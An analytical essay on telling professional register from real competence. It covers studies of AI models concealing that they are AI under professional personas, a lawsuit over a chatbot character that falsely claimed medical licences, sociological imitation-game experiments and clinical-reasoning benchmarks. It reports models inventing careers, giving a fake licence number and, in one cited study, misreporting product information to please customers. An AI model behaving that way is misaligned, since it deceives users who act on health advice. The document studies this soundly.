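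Xiao and colleagues tested only GPT-4o mini, a small model from July 2024. Most of the models in the accuracy studies are of a similar age, and even o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash date from 2025. These experiments cannot show how a role would affect a stronger model. It might have even less unused competence for the role to bring out, or it might follow the role more closely and gain or lose more accuracy as a result.

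### What models say about their qualifications

Professionals often cite their training and experience to explain why someone should believe them. A model in a professional role can make the same kind of claim. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, tested how often models admit to being an AI when asked about their expertise.

Sixteen open models, with between 4 and 671 billion parameters, answered the same four questions in every conversation: how they had acquired their knowledge, how they reasoned, what their limitations were, and how they could justify their way of forming beliefs. None of the questions directly asked whether the speaker was an AI. Each model had 50 conversations under each of six sets of instructions, which gave 19,200 answers in total. One of the sixteen, GPT-OSS-120B, also judged whether each answer, including its own, acknowledged being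 an AI, even indirectly, such as by describing the model's training.

| Instructions | Answers that acknowledged being an AI |
|---|---|
| Helpful AI assistant | 99.9% |
| None | 99.8% |
| Financial adviser | 60.1% |
| Small business owner | 34.3% |
| Classical musician | 26.5% |
| Neurosurgeon | 24.0% |

The average for the four professional roles was 36.2%. The neurosurgeon role had its strongest effect on the first question, about the source of the model's knowledge. Models acknowledged being an AI in only 3.8% of those answers, or about 30 of 800. In one conversation, a model invented a career that included medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations over 25 years. It also mentioned uncertainty and the limits of its knowledge, and this modest tone would have reassured a reader who distrusted overconfident machines.

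The prompts gave the models a basis for these careers. The neurosurgeon prompt described a renowned surgeon with 25 years of experience at top medical centres, and the financial adviser prompt mentioned hundreds of clients. Diep tried only one wording for each role, so the difference between the roles may come from the biographies rather than the professions. A model can also reasonably stay in character when the person who wrote the prompt reads the answers, but this becomes a problem when a business writes the prompt and its customers see only the replies.

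In a further experiment with the neurosurgeon role, Diep changed the instructions slightly and collected another 12,800 answers.

| Change to the neurosurgeon prompt | Answers that acknowledged being an AI |
|---|---|
| "You are" became "You are roleplaying as" | 12.4% |
| None | 22.7% |
| Added "Always prioritize honesty" | 26.2% |
| Added "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" | 66.6% |

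The models could evidently tell the truth about themselves without giving up the role, but they rarely did so when told only to be honest in general. They needed an instruction that named the situation. Much of professional judgment involves applying a general duty to a case that nobody has spelled out, and most of these models did this poorly. Calling the role a role-play made matters worse, perhaps because it encouraged them to stay in character.

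Giving models permission to answer honestly raised the rate by more than 10 points in 12 of the 16 models, but the effect ranged from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 89.5. Larger models were not reliably more open than smaller ones. Among models with 10 to 30 billion parameters, the average rate in professional roles varied by 57 points.

Diep labelled a sample of answers by hand to check the judge, and agreed with it on 168 of the 177 that remained in the final dataset. The audit covered only open models, so it does not show how often commercial assistants would do the same. It also did not measure whether anyone believed what the models wrote.

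### The Pennsylvania case

On 1 May 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies over a similar invented career. The company runs Character.AI, where users create chatbot characters and talk to those made by others. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), a state investigator opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, which users had already interacted with about 45,500 times. The character's description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient."

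The investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. The character, Emilie, mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could assess him for medication, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It claimed to have studied at Imperial College London, practised for seven years and registered with the General Medical Council in Britain. He asked whether it was also licensed in Pennsylvania, and it said yes, added that it had worked for a time in Philadelphia, and gave an invalid licence number.

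A psychiatrist trained in London would use the words "remit" and "assessment" and refer to the British regulator by name. The claim to a Pennsylvania licence looks more like sycophancy, since the character made it only after the investigator named the state. A psychiatrist without a licence there would have said so, and might have helped the patient find someone who had one.

Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act forbids unlicensed people from practising medicine or presenting themselves as authorised to practise it, for example by using a title. The state's case therefore does not depend on whether the character gave good psychiatric advice, and the state does not have to show that anyone was harmed. The law firm Cooley concludes that a violation appears easy to prove. In announcing the suit, the state said that other characters on the service also claimed to be licensed medical professionals.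 It is seeking a court order to stop the conduct.

Character Technologies replied that users create the characters, which are fictional and meant for entertainment and role-play. It also said that notices in each chat tell users that characters are not real people, that everything a character says should be treated as fiction, and that they should not rely on characters for professional advice. The reply has some force, because novel readers do not expect a fictional doctor to hold a licence. But the character contradicted the notice, and a user who asked it directly got the false answer. Cooley warns that disclaimers may not protect a company, and that a regulator could use them as evidence that the company knew the law.

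In June 2026, a reporter for the news organisation Spotlight PA repeated the investigator's approach on other companion and role-play services (White, 2026, *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*). When prompted, doctor characters on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI all gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers. Where a service had no ready-made doctor, the reporter created one by writing a description, so the test shows what these services allowed but not how often ordinary users met such a character.

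Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026 and put itself up for sale. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company cited "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". The Pennsylvania suit was one of these difficulties. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) also describes several lawsuits by families who said their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the service.

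On 2 December the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC was the winning bidder for the service, its brand and its AI models. The company expects the service to keep running under the new owner. State regulators opposed the sale ahead of a December court hearing, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). It appears to be still undecided whether a chatbot's claim to hold a medical licence breaks Pennsylvania law.

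### Rules on claimed credentials

Pennsylvania relied on a law written for people, but other states have passed laws that name AI directly, some of which focus on titles. Since January 2026, Oregon has barred any "nonhuman entity", including an AI agent, from using a professional nursing title, according to Health Law Advisor, a blog by the law firm Epstein Becker Green. Delaware's law, as Cooley describes it, covers "doctor" as well as nursing titles, and also bars AI from holding a licence or practising medicine. California regulates chatbots that impersonate licensed health professionals or otherwise mislead people about their clinical credentials or capabilities.

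A ban on titles would apply to Emilie, but it would do little about professional register used without a title. The incorrect expert reply about simvastatin in the earlier example is dangerous, yet it uses no title and claims no qualification. California's reference to capabilities might cover such replies if a court decided that confident clinical prose can mislead people about what a chatbot can do.

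Nebraska and Idaho have instead passed disclosure laws, which take effect in July 2027. If a reasonable person would believe they were talking to a human, the operator must state clearly and conspicuously that they are talking to an AI. This would correct that false belief, but the user would still have to decide whether the AI pharmacist's advice is right.

Some states restrict the service itself. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Such a ban doesn't depend on how a chatbot presents itself, but it treats competent and incompetent systems alike. Utah has tried a more flexible approach with ElizaChat, a mental health app that operates under terms agreed with the state in exchange for some relief from regulation.

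Cooley advises companies to decide where general health information ends and clinical advice begins, and to enforce that line in the model and in content moderation, not just with disclaimers. Diep's results suggest that this would take a lot of testing, because a company that had tested one role would still know little about how a model behaves in another. Some models acknowledged being an AI 55 to 69 points more often when cast as a financial adviser than as a neurosurgeon.

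## Whether listeners can tell the register from the competence

Since the mid-2000s, sociologists have tested how well people judge experts whose work they cannot check. In those tests, people who know a field well can usually spot an ordinary outsider, while people who don't know it rate nearly everyone the same.

### Talking about the work and doing it

In 1972, Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, first interviewed physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, which are faint ripples in space and time. For about ten years from the mid-1990s, he went to most of their conferences worldwide. By the late 1990s he could discuss technical matters with them fluently, although he could not do their calculations, build their equipment or contribute to their papers.

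Collins and Robert Evans call this fluency interactional expertise and distinguish it from the contributory expertise of people who can do the work. Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, stresses that interactional expertise allows someone to make sound technical judgments, and so is more than "talking the talk". The manager of a large physics project, for example, chooses between technologies without doing the engineers' work. Similarly, someone who had spent years talking with pharmacists might know which statin is dangerous with clarithromycin, and why, without being fit to run a pharmacy.

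An actor might pick up a pharmacist's register in a few weeks, but interactional expertise, the ability to talk as a specialist does, takes much longer. Collins describes acquiring it as a long and hard process that depends on conversation with practitioners, and he thinks reading is no substitute. Someone who reads a field's journals without knowing its members can't tell which papers the specialists ignore, because those papers look just like the others.

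Collins and Evans (2015) argue in *Expertise Revisited I* that although a community can develop its language only if its members do the work, an individual can learn that language, and the understanding it contains, through talk alone. Their strong interactional hypothesis holds that an outsider can in principle become so fluent that no language-only test could distinguish them from a practitioner. If this is true, some speakers will pass any interview whether or not they can do the work, and the only way to find out is to watch them try.

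### Passing as a physicist

Collins and Evans test their ideas with the imitation game, which they adapted from Alan Turing's test of machine intelligence. A judge from a particular group sends questions to two hidden people, one who belongs to the group and one who pretends to, and tries to work out which is which.

To test Collins, a gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions, and Collins and a second physicist each answered them by email. Nine other physicists then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was by Collins. Seven could not tell which was his, and two took him for the physicist. Evans failed a similar test. Plaisance and Kennedy (2014) point out in *A Pluralistic Approach to Interactional Expertise* that he knew a lot about the subject but had not spent years among the physicists.

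The rules favoured Collins in some ways. Collins and Evans acknowledge that they banned mathematical questions, and that nobody asked personal ones, such as who had supervised his doctorate. They also edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style, and the judges had to concentrate on the substance.

The editing removed much of the register, so Collins passed mainly on the content of his answers. His success is evidence that years of exposure to experts' talk can teach more than manner, which supports the view that experts' words can convey their judgment. It is much weaker evidence that a professional manner can hide ignorance from experts.

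*An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) reports a later test that measured listeners as well as speakers. By 2015, Collins was going to only about one physics meeting a year, and he wanted to know how far his expertise had faded. A physicist wrote eight new questions, such as how a laser ten times as powerful would affect a detector's sensitivity. Nine people answered, including Collins, and several kinds of marker scored each answer from 1 ("does not know GW physics") to 4 ("knows GW physics"), for a maximum total of 32.

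| Who marked the answers | Three gravitational-wave physicists | Three astronomers and astrophysicists | Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 | 17 | 25 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 27 | 23 | 20 | 27 |
| Two physicists from other specialties | 22 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Two other social scientists | 19 | 17 | 19 | 20 |

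The gravitational-wave physicists' marks for their own colleagues and for the astronomers differed by eight points, although the astronomers worked in the same department and had been hearing about the subject for years. The social scientists with no background in it gave everyone marks within three points of each other, and Collins got the highest. He concluded that the public is very easy to fool because all experts look the same to them. Two markers are far too few to establish that, although the pattern across the four groups is what his theory predicts.

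The results for the two physicists from other specialties are more surprising. One gave the gravitational-wave physicists 25 and everyone else 18 or 19, and Collins suspects this marker may have been reacting to style. The other gave all four groups between 17 and 19. General training in physics seems to have helped little with judging work in a narrow specialty. If the same is true in medicine, having any available doctor check a model's advice may be a weaker safeguard than it sounds.

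Collins also caught himself making a mistake that sounded expert. One question asked why engineers might build a detector underground. He marked the physicists down for leaving out what he considered the main reason, that moving air changes the gravitational pull on the detector's mirrors. His explanation had been correct ten years earlier, but physicists had since found that tiny ripples in the ground matter more. A model can make the same kind of mistake if the text it learned from is out of date.

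### Colour-blind and blind participants

Few people can spend ten years among physicists, so Collins and Evans looked for groups that had been listening to another group all their lives, such as colour-blind people, who grow up hearing others talk about colour. *Experiments with interactional expertise* (Collins, Evans and colleagues, 2006) found that judges could not tell people who were well versed in a group's language from its full members, but could pick out people who were not well versed in it. In an interview quoted in Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008), Collins said that colour-blind people had proved "indistinguishable from color perceivers".

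The contrast was greatest for blindness. Blind people passed as sighted 86% of the time, while sighted people passed as blind only 13% of the time. Blind people talk with sighted people all their lives, but most sighted people rarely talk to anyone who is blind. The samples were small. Collins and Evans had designed the experiment to find where their hypothesis failed, and they were surprised that it didn't fail.

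In an example from *A thousand words is worth a picture* (Collins and Evans, 2016), a sighted judge asked a participant who had lost their sight in early childhood how accurately someone could see whether a tennis ball had touched the line or landed a millimetre or a centimetre outside it. The participant replied that players are rarely in the right position to judge, and that even a line judge could not see a gap of one millimetre. The answer is good, but a person could work out most of it from knowing how small a millimetre is, without understanding much about tennis.

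Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021), in *The Modified Imitation Game*, ran a more controlled version. They asked eight blind and eight sighted people to describe how they cross a street, once as themselves and once while pretending to belong to the other group. Then 221 judges read or listened to the 32 descriptions one at a time and decided whether each was genuine. The judges were blind people, sighted specialists who teach blind people to get around, and sighted people who had little contact with anyone blind.

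The researchers measured accuracy with a statistic called d′, which separates a judge's ability to tell two things apart from any general tendency to answer yes:

> d′ = z(share of genuine descriptions accepted) − z(share of pretended descriptions accepted)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, and a d′ of zero means the judge is guessing. The percentages in the table show how often a judge who favors neither answer would be right at each value of d′.

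| Judges | Genuine blind speaker or sighted pretender? | Genuine sighted speaker or blind pretender? |
|---|---|---|
| 46 blind people | 0.94 (68%) | 0.24 (55%) |
| 39 mobility specialists | 0.68 (63%) | 0.40 (58%) |
| 136 other sighted people | 0.44 (59%) | 0.67 (63%) |

Blind judges were the best at spotting sighted pretenders, as Collins and Evans would expect. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, sighted judges did better than chance at spotting blind pretenders, so a lifetime of listening had not made their imitation perfect. Mobility specialists seemed better than other sighted judges at spotting sighted pretenders, but the difference was not statistically significant.

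Detail may have given some pretenders away. Blind people's genuine descriptions averaged 338 words, compared with 184 for sighted people's imitations. One blind speaker explained that a person with a guide dog should finish crossing even if the light changes, because turning back is dangerous. A sighted pretender gave roughly the answer anyone would guess, which was to listen for traffic and feel with a cane for lines or other markers at the crossing.

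Across both tasks, judges also leaned towards calling the descriptions they read genuine, and they were right in 4,206 of 7,072 decisions (59%). They knew from the start that some of the speakers were pretending, whereas a patient who consults a doctor normally has no such warning.

### Objections to the imitation game

Plaisance and Kennedy object that the game can reject people who know a great deal but don't sound like conventional experts. Their main example is AIDS activists who learned the language of medical research and persuaded researchers to change their drug trials. The activists criticised the medical establishment, and many had no academic training, so a panel of doctors might have identified them immediately. Plaisance and Kennedy would rather ask whether a person can have a productive exchange with specialists.

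Collins and Evans reply that they never made passing the game a requirement, and that most of their experiments compare groups, not individuals. They also worry that a looser definition would let people claim expertise without showing any grounds for it. Language models make the original objection more pressing because sounding like a conventional expert is one of the things they do best. A test that rewards this would favour a model over a knowledgeable patient.

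Rodrigo Ribeiro and Francisco Lima argued that nobody had produced a single example of expertise learned from language alone. Collins, for instance, had visited the physicists' detectors as well as talking to the physicists. Ribeiro and Lima also argued that the results reflect the judges' skill as much as the pretenders'. For example, a colour-blind judge can catch a pretender by asking about traffic lights, because colour-blind people know that others wrongly think they tell the lights apart by position.

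Collins and Evans accept that the judge matters. They argue that visitors to a detector see concrete covers and steel tubes, and learn nothing from them about how it works. They also describe a conversation between Collins and the manager of LIGO, the large American detector project, who thought that light bouncing off the tube walls was causing noise in a Japanese detector. Collins told him that shaking the tube made no difference to the output, and the manager changed his mind without shaking it himself. The anecdote shows that a physicist can learn a fact about equipment from a conversation, but the manager already knew how such equipment behaves.

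*Spot the physicist* (Physics World, 2008), a review of Collins and Evans's book *Rethinking Expertise*, criticized the ban on mathematics. The reviewer pointed out that one mathematical problem would have exposed Collins, and that a working gravitational-wave experimenter called mathematics central to the job. The reviewer also thought that a physicist from another field would referee a paper better than a sociologist who could pass the game. The 2015 marks give this last claim little support, but scoring short answers is a poor substitute for refereeing, which allows time to check the calculations.

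A review in American Scientist (2008) raised a more practical difficulty, that jurors and patients can't use the theory to decide which expert to trust, or even which kind of expert they need. The theory also largely leaves out the institutions that certify experts. Most people don't test a doctor's medical knowledge before accepting treatment, because they assume a university, a regulator and an employer already have.

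### People who posed as doctors

Zholia Alemi worked as a psychiatrist in Britain for about twenty years without a medical degree. She had studied at the University of Auckland but never qualified as a doctor. In 1995 she registered with the General Medical Council using a forged degree certificate and a forged letter confirming it. At the time, the council let graduates from some Commonwealth countries register without taking its usual examination, so nobody tested her knowledge when she registered.

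She moved between posts around the country, which prosecutors said helped her avoid suspicion. Her clinical work did not expose her. After a court jailed her in 2018 for forging an elderly patient's will, a local newspaper reporter, Phil Coleman, looked into her past and discovered that she had never qualified. A jury in Manchester convicted her of fraud and forgery in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to seven years in prison.

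Gert Postel, who had trained as a postman, used forged papers and held a senior post at a psychiatric hospital in the German state of Saxony from 1995 to 1997. He wrote expert reports for courts and supervised qualified doctors, who could presumably correct or work around many of his mistakes. He was caught when someone connected him with an earlier fraud in Flensburg, where he had posed as a public health doctor in the 1980s. A court in Leipzig sentenced him to four years in prison in 1999.

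Postel later said he had used an invented diagnosis in front of psychiatrists and none of them objected. His word is poor evidence because he had every reason to make his colleagues look foolish, but people often repeat the story as proof that psychiatric language is empty. The court case establishes that he held the job, but not how well he did it.

The American impostor Ferdinand Demara served as a surgeon in the Canadian navy in 1951, during the Korean War, under the name of a real doctor, Joseph Cyr. He was the only doctor on his ship, so nobody aboard was qualified to check his work. Newspaper reports of his operations reached the real Cyr's family within months and exposed him. Many of the details that made him famous call for caution because they come from a 1959 biography that relied heavily on his own account.

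In *Dr. Golem* (2005), Collins and the sociologist Trevor Pinch argue that medical incompetence seldom gives bogus doctors away. Hospitals expect newly qualified doctors to be clumsy, and experienced nurses and colleagues quietly help them. An impostor receives the same help and after a few years may have learned much of the job. By then, the impostor may differ from a mediocre doctor mainly in lacking formal qualifications.

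Known cases give a distorted picture of how easily impostors succeed. Suppose that 100 people try to practise medicine with forged papers. Hospitals catch 80 of them within weeks, 15 work for years before someone exposes them, and five are never caught. Newspapers write mostly about the 15, so their readers conclude that hospitals rarely notice an impostor, even though the hospitals quickly caught four out of five. Nobody can study the five who were never caught, so nobody knows whether they were the most competent or just the luckiest.

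The cases still show that colleagues can work beside an impostor for a long time without raising an effective alarm, but not that they would have failed to spot the impostor if they had tried. The judge in an imitation game is looking for a pretender, whereas hospital staff have good reasons to assume that there isn't one.

### The Dr. Fox lecture

In *The Doctor Fox Lecture* (1973), Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly tested an audience's judgment by hiring an actor to lecture on game theory in the education of physicians. They coached him to fill the lecture and the discussion afterwards with double talk, invented words, contradictions and jokes, and introduced him as Dr. Myron L. Fox, an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour.

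Eleven psychiatrists, psychologists and social workers heard Dr. Fox in person. Another 11 mental health professionals and 33 educators and administrators then watched a recording. Most of the answers on an eight-item questionnaire were favourable, including those on whether he had stimulated their thinking. Nobody spotted the hoax, and one person claimed to have read his publications.

The experiment had no comparison group that heard a sound lecture from the same actor, so it can't show how much difference real content would have made. None of the audiences specialised in game theory, and several of the questions were about presentation, which was good. Like Collins's two social scientists, the listeners had little basis for judgement.

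Eyal Peer and Elisha Babad repeated the study with the original recording in *The Doctor Fox Research (1973) Rerevisited* (2014). Their students also found the speaker entertaining and gave the lecture good ratings, but when the researchers asked directly whether they had learned anything, the students did not claim that they had.

A person may rate advice highly because it is pleasant to read, but be more sceptical when asked whether it helped them decide. For preference training, developers usually ask people which answer they prefer, which is closer to the original Dr. Fox questionnaire than asking whether the answer helped.

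### Readers of AI advice

Medical answers are a harder case than an entertaining lecture because readers expect to act on them. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 300 people answers to health questions, some written by doctors and others by a model. Physicians had sorted the model's answers into high and low accuracy. The participants could not reliably tell the model's answers from the doctors'.

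Participants rated the model's inaccurate answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and said they were about as likely to follow them. A patient who receives the wrong but expert-sounding reply about simvastatin is in a similar situation. However, the participants only said what they would do, and they could not look anything up or ask a pharmacist.

Identifying who wrote a piece of advice is a different task from judging the advice. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on legal advice with 288 people. When participants didn't know who had written the advice, they were more willing to act on a model's than on a lawyer's. In the last experiment, participants told the two apart more often than chance would predict. People can evidently notice something about a model's style without treating it as a reason for doubt.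 The experiments measured willingness to act, not whether the advice was sound, so the preference was not necessarily a mistake.

Some features of style measurably affect trust. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025) that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers, although the extra length did not improve accuracy. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions with help from a simulated AI search engine. When the AI expressed uncertainty in the first person, participants agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers.

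Listeners therefore do respond to a warning when they get one. But a model that imitates experts can sound firm whether or not it has grounds to, as the wrist example showed. Readers also do worse when a model has learned to persuade people like them, as the raters did in Wen and colleagues' experiment with programs. All of these studies used models from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may make fewer errors for readers to miss.

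### How far models resemble impostors

Alemi and Postel knew they had no medical degree. An impostor who knows this can avoid difficult cases, copy a colleague's decision or find a new job when people start asking questions. A model may produce false professional prose without any such plan.

In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) describes asking ChatGPT who he was. It listed six books as his. One had a mistake in the title and the wrong date, one apparently didn't exist, and two were other people's books with altered titles. Nothing in the list's format or style would have made an innocent reader suspicious. Collins could see the errors because he knew what he had written.

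He explains such answers by the order in which people and models learn. Children learn from their families that truth and lies differ long before they learn a profession, while developers try to correct a model after it has learned from an enormous amount of text. He concludes that ChatGPT does not know what truth is, which goes too far as a general account of models. In the simulated shop that Liang and colleagues studied, a model trained to please customers mostly kept its information about the products but stopped reporting it accurately.

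A reporter could expose Alemi by asking a university whether she had graduated, but that kind of check doesn't work on a model either. If a chatbot claims a licence, a user can look up the number and find that it is false. But an unlicensed model may give excellent advice, and its advice may be wrong even if it never claims a licence, so the only useful check is on the work itself.

Hospitals also protected patients from impostors in ways that a private conversation with a chatbot does not. A nurse could question a strange dose and a pharmacist could refuse to dispense it. But correcting errors before they caused visible harm also made the impostor harder to detect. A hospital that uses a model can provide similar checks, but they may hide how often the model makes mistakes.

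Impostors also learned on the job. A false doctor saw some patients recover and others return, and heard what colleagues said about them. A model in ordinary use can use what a user tells it, but its parameters do not change during the conversation, and it seldom receives information about what happened to the patient. Its developer may use feedback to train a later version, though much of that feedback records whether users liked the answer.

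In Collins's theory, people learn from language through conversation within a community. A model that has learned only from text seems an even purer case of learning from language than a blind person who talks about tennis, but Collins and Thorne (2026) argue in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* that models lack access to the talk through which specialists decide what to take seriously.

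Their main example is a paper by a physics professor that attacked the standard method of detecting gravitational waves. In a 2014 study, Collins sent it to a small group of specialists and asked whether they would follow it up. One called it "professionally done" and praised its clear text, equations and figures, but they all ignored it. This was because they had never heard of the author or the journal, the author had few scientific achievements, the paper cited mostly a small circle, and it resembled other attacks on relativity that the field had long rejected.

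The physicists could recognise good register and still give it almost no weight, which lay readers find so hard. They could do this partly because they knew the people involved. In an earlier case, Collins found that he was the only person in the field who had read a 1996 paper by Joseph Weber, a pioneer whose claims his colleagues no longer found credible. In 2015 the same paper still passed the automatic screening of the main website where physicists post their work.

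Collins and Thorne accept that a model might learn some of these signals from written sources. They doubt that physicists would be comfortable with that, because a statistical rule against unfamiliar ideas would also reject the rare good one. They also expect models to be much safer guides where the written record is settled. When they asked 18 models and model versions whether vaccines cause autism, all correctly said no. The physicists' study predates these models, so it can't show how well one would have judged the professor's paper.

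*More problems of large language models* (2026), a follow-up to Collins's 2024 paper, sorts models' failures into 13 kinds, three of which concern "failures of reflexivity". Collins and Thorne use reflexivity to mean the habit of assessing one's own expertise before making a claim, which they find in people but not in models. Kang and colleagues' experiments suggest that training can produce a simple version of that habit, since their models learned to say "I don't know" more often as questions became less familiar. A listener who can't judge the answer could at least use such an admission, if the model makes it on the right questions.

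## Whether the gap persists in current models

Models have become much more competent since researchers ran those studies of how people judge AI advice. One measure is FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics whose answers a program can check, so a professional tone doesn't raise the score. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on its hardest tier. Claude Fable 5 later scored 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. By September the best score had risen to 98%, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for the model that achieved it.

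### Where competence has caught up

Current models can also complete much longer tasks than earlier ones could. METR, a research organisation, estimates the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, puts the figure at about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. Clients expect a professional to succeed much more than half the time, so these figures don't show what models can do reliably.

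In medicine, even older models have beaten doctors at diagnosis. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarises a study in *Science* in which o1 outperformed physicians on a range of hard tasks, including 143 case conferences from the New England Journal of Medicine. The study also tested o1 on real emergency patients at triage, when the least was known about them, and it scored 67%, compared with 50 to 55% for two attending physicians.

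*Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a critical response, points out that the difference was no longer statistically significant by the time the patients were admitted. It adds that the emergency comparison is the most reliable, because the other five experiments compared the model with doctors whom different graders had scored on different cases. According to Narang's *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, the model was o1-preview, which is about two years old.

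Google's medical model AMIE, working with even less information, listed the right diagnosis more often than unassisted physicians on more than 300 of the same journal's cases, NEJM Journal Watch reports. AMIE had only the history of the illness, while the physicians also had the test results. Results like these are hard to explain if models have learned only how doctors write.

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, found that the newest models fail in different ways from earlier ones. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he describes asking Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business. The model considered 22 ideas, read public agendas from 201 city and county governments, and planned a service that would tell equipment sellers about public projects before bidding opened. He wrote that he would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had produced it.

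Mollick also had the model recreate a demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. He found no major errors, but the first version was joyless, and its confident readings of poems left out what Auden had said about them. The model fixed each problem within minutes of being told, but identified none of them unprompted. This is one user's experience, but it suggests that checking facts is no longer enough to find a model's weaknesses.

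### Tests that look past the prose

The simplest way to separate competence from register is to ignore the prose and check the outcome, such as whether a program runs or a diagnosis proves correct. Outcomes are a good measure only over many cases, because in a single case a guess can succeed and a sensible decision can turn out badly. Many professional decisions also have no recorded outcome.

A second method is to alter a case so that the familiar answer becomes wrong, such as by replacing simvastatin with rosuvastatin in the earlier example. Suppose a test has 100 pairs of questions that differ only in the drug, and a model always advises stopping the statin. The model would get half of the 200 questions right, but it would score zero if a pair counted only when both answers were right.

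Trick questions are similar, because the obvious answer is wrong. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that models had reached top scores on much more technical tests but still not on SimpleBench, a set of such questions. The researchers connect this with models' tendency to accept the premise of a request without questioning it.

Altered tasks can also show that a model's skill is genuine. The research group Epoch AI tested models on the video game Slay the Spire, which is nearly ten years old and widely discussed, and then on its 2026 sequel. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra won 17% of games at the original's hardest setting and 35% at the sequel's. The model won more often because the sequel's hardest setting is easier, but its skill clearly didn't all come from what people had written about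 the first game.

The script concordance test, which medical schools have used for decades, measures how new information changes a decision. The candidate reads about a patient and a possible diagnosis or treatment, learns one more fact, and says how much more or less likely or suitable that option has become. Experts often disagree about this, so the usual scoring gives partial credit:

> credit = experts who chose this answer / experts who chose the most popular answer

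In an invented example, a pharmacist suspects that simvastatin is causing a woman's muscle pain, then learns that she ran a marathon the day before. Ten experts say how this changes their suspicion.

| Effect on the suspicion | Experts who chose it | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Much weaker | 2 | 0.33 |
| Somewhat weaker | 6 | 1 |
| No change | 2 | 0.33 |
| Somewhat or much stronger | 0 | 0 |

A candidate who knows that simvastatin can damage muscle and that marathons cause pain still has to weigh one against the other. Someone who overreacts to every new fact loses two-thirds of the credit here. But the score measures agreement with a panel, which can be wrong.

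The fourth method is to compare a report with the work behind it, such as a discharge letter with the patient's record, or a research paper with the code, data and logs. This takes much longer than reading the report, but it can reveal that a correct-looking sentence describes something that never happened or leaves out something that did.

### Clinical and therapeutic judgment

In 2025, McCoy and colleagues published a script concordance benchmark for language models in NEJM AI. *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* reports that it has 750 questions from ten international datasets. The ten models they tested did about as well as junior medical students but worse than senior residents and attending physicians, according to ICT&health's *Study*. AusDoc's *AI can't beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* reports that the researchers blamed overconfidence. Overconfidence would be expected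 in a model trained on the firm conclusions of doctors who had more information than the model does.

Those models are now at least a year old, so the result may not describe the strongest models of late 2026. Updating the comparison is slow because it needs a panel of experts. *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners* describes an attempt to replace the panel with six language models. That might help to train students, but it would be a poor way to test models, since a model could get full marks by making the same mistakes as those six.

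In a newer study, researchers at the American hospital group Mass General Brigham tested 21 models on 29 whole cases from a standard medical reference, giving them the information in stages. Once they had all the relevant information, every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, according to Technology Networks. But Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* reports that the models did poorly at the earlier step of listing the diagnoses a doctor should consider and test for.

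The researchers combined accuracy in five kinds of clinical reasoning by plotting them as the corners of a polygon and measuring its area, as HealthDay (2026) describes. If the five scores lie along the spokes of a regular pentagon, the share of the full pentagon that they cover is:

> share = (s₁s₂ + s₂s₃ + s₃s₄ + s₄s₅ + s₅s₁) / 5

A hypothetical model that scores 90% on four kinds of reasoning and 20% on the fifth has an average of 76% but covers only 56% of the pentagon. A weakness earlier in the process is therefore easier to see with this measure than with an average, even when the final diagnoses are strong.

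This study compared models with reference answers, whereas the one in Science compared o1 with doctors and found that it did better precisely when information was scarce. The results seem to conflict, but a model can fall well short of a reference answer and still do better than a busy doctor at triage. The comparison with doctors is more informative for a hospital deciding whether to use a model, provided the model and the doctors have the same patients and the same information.

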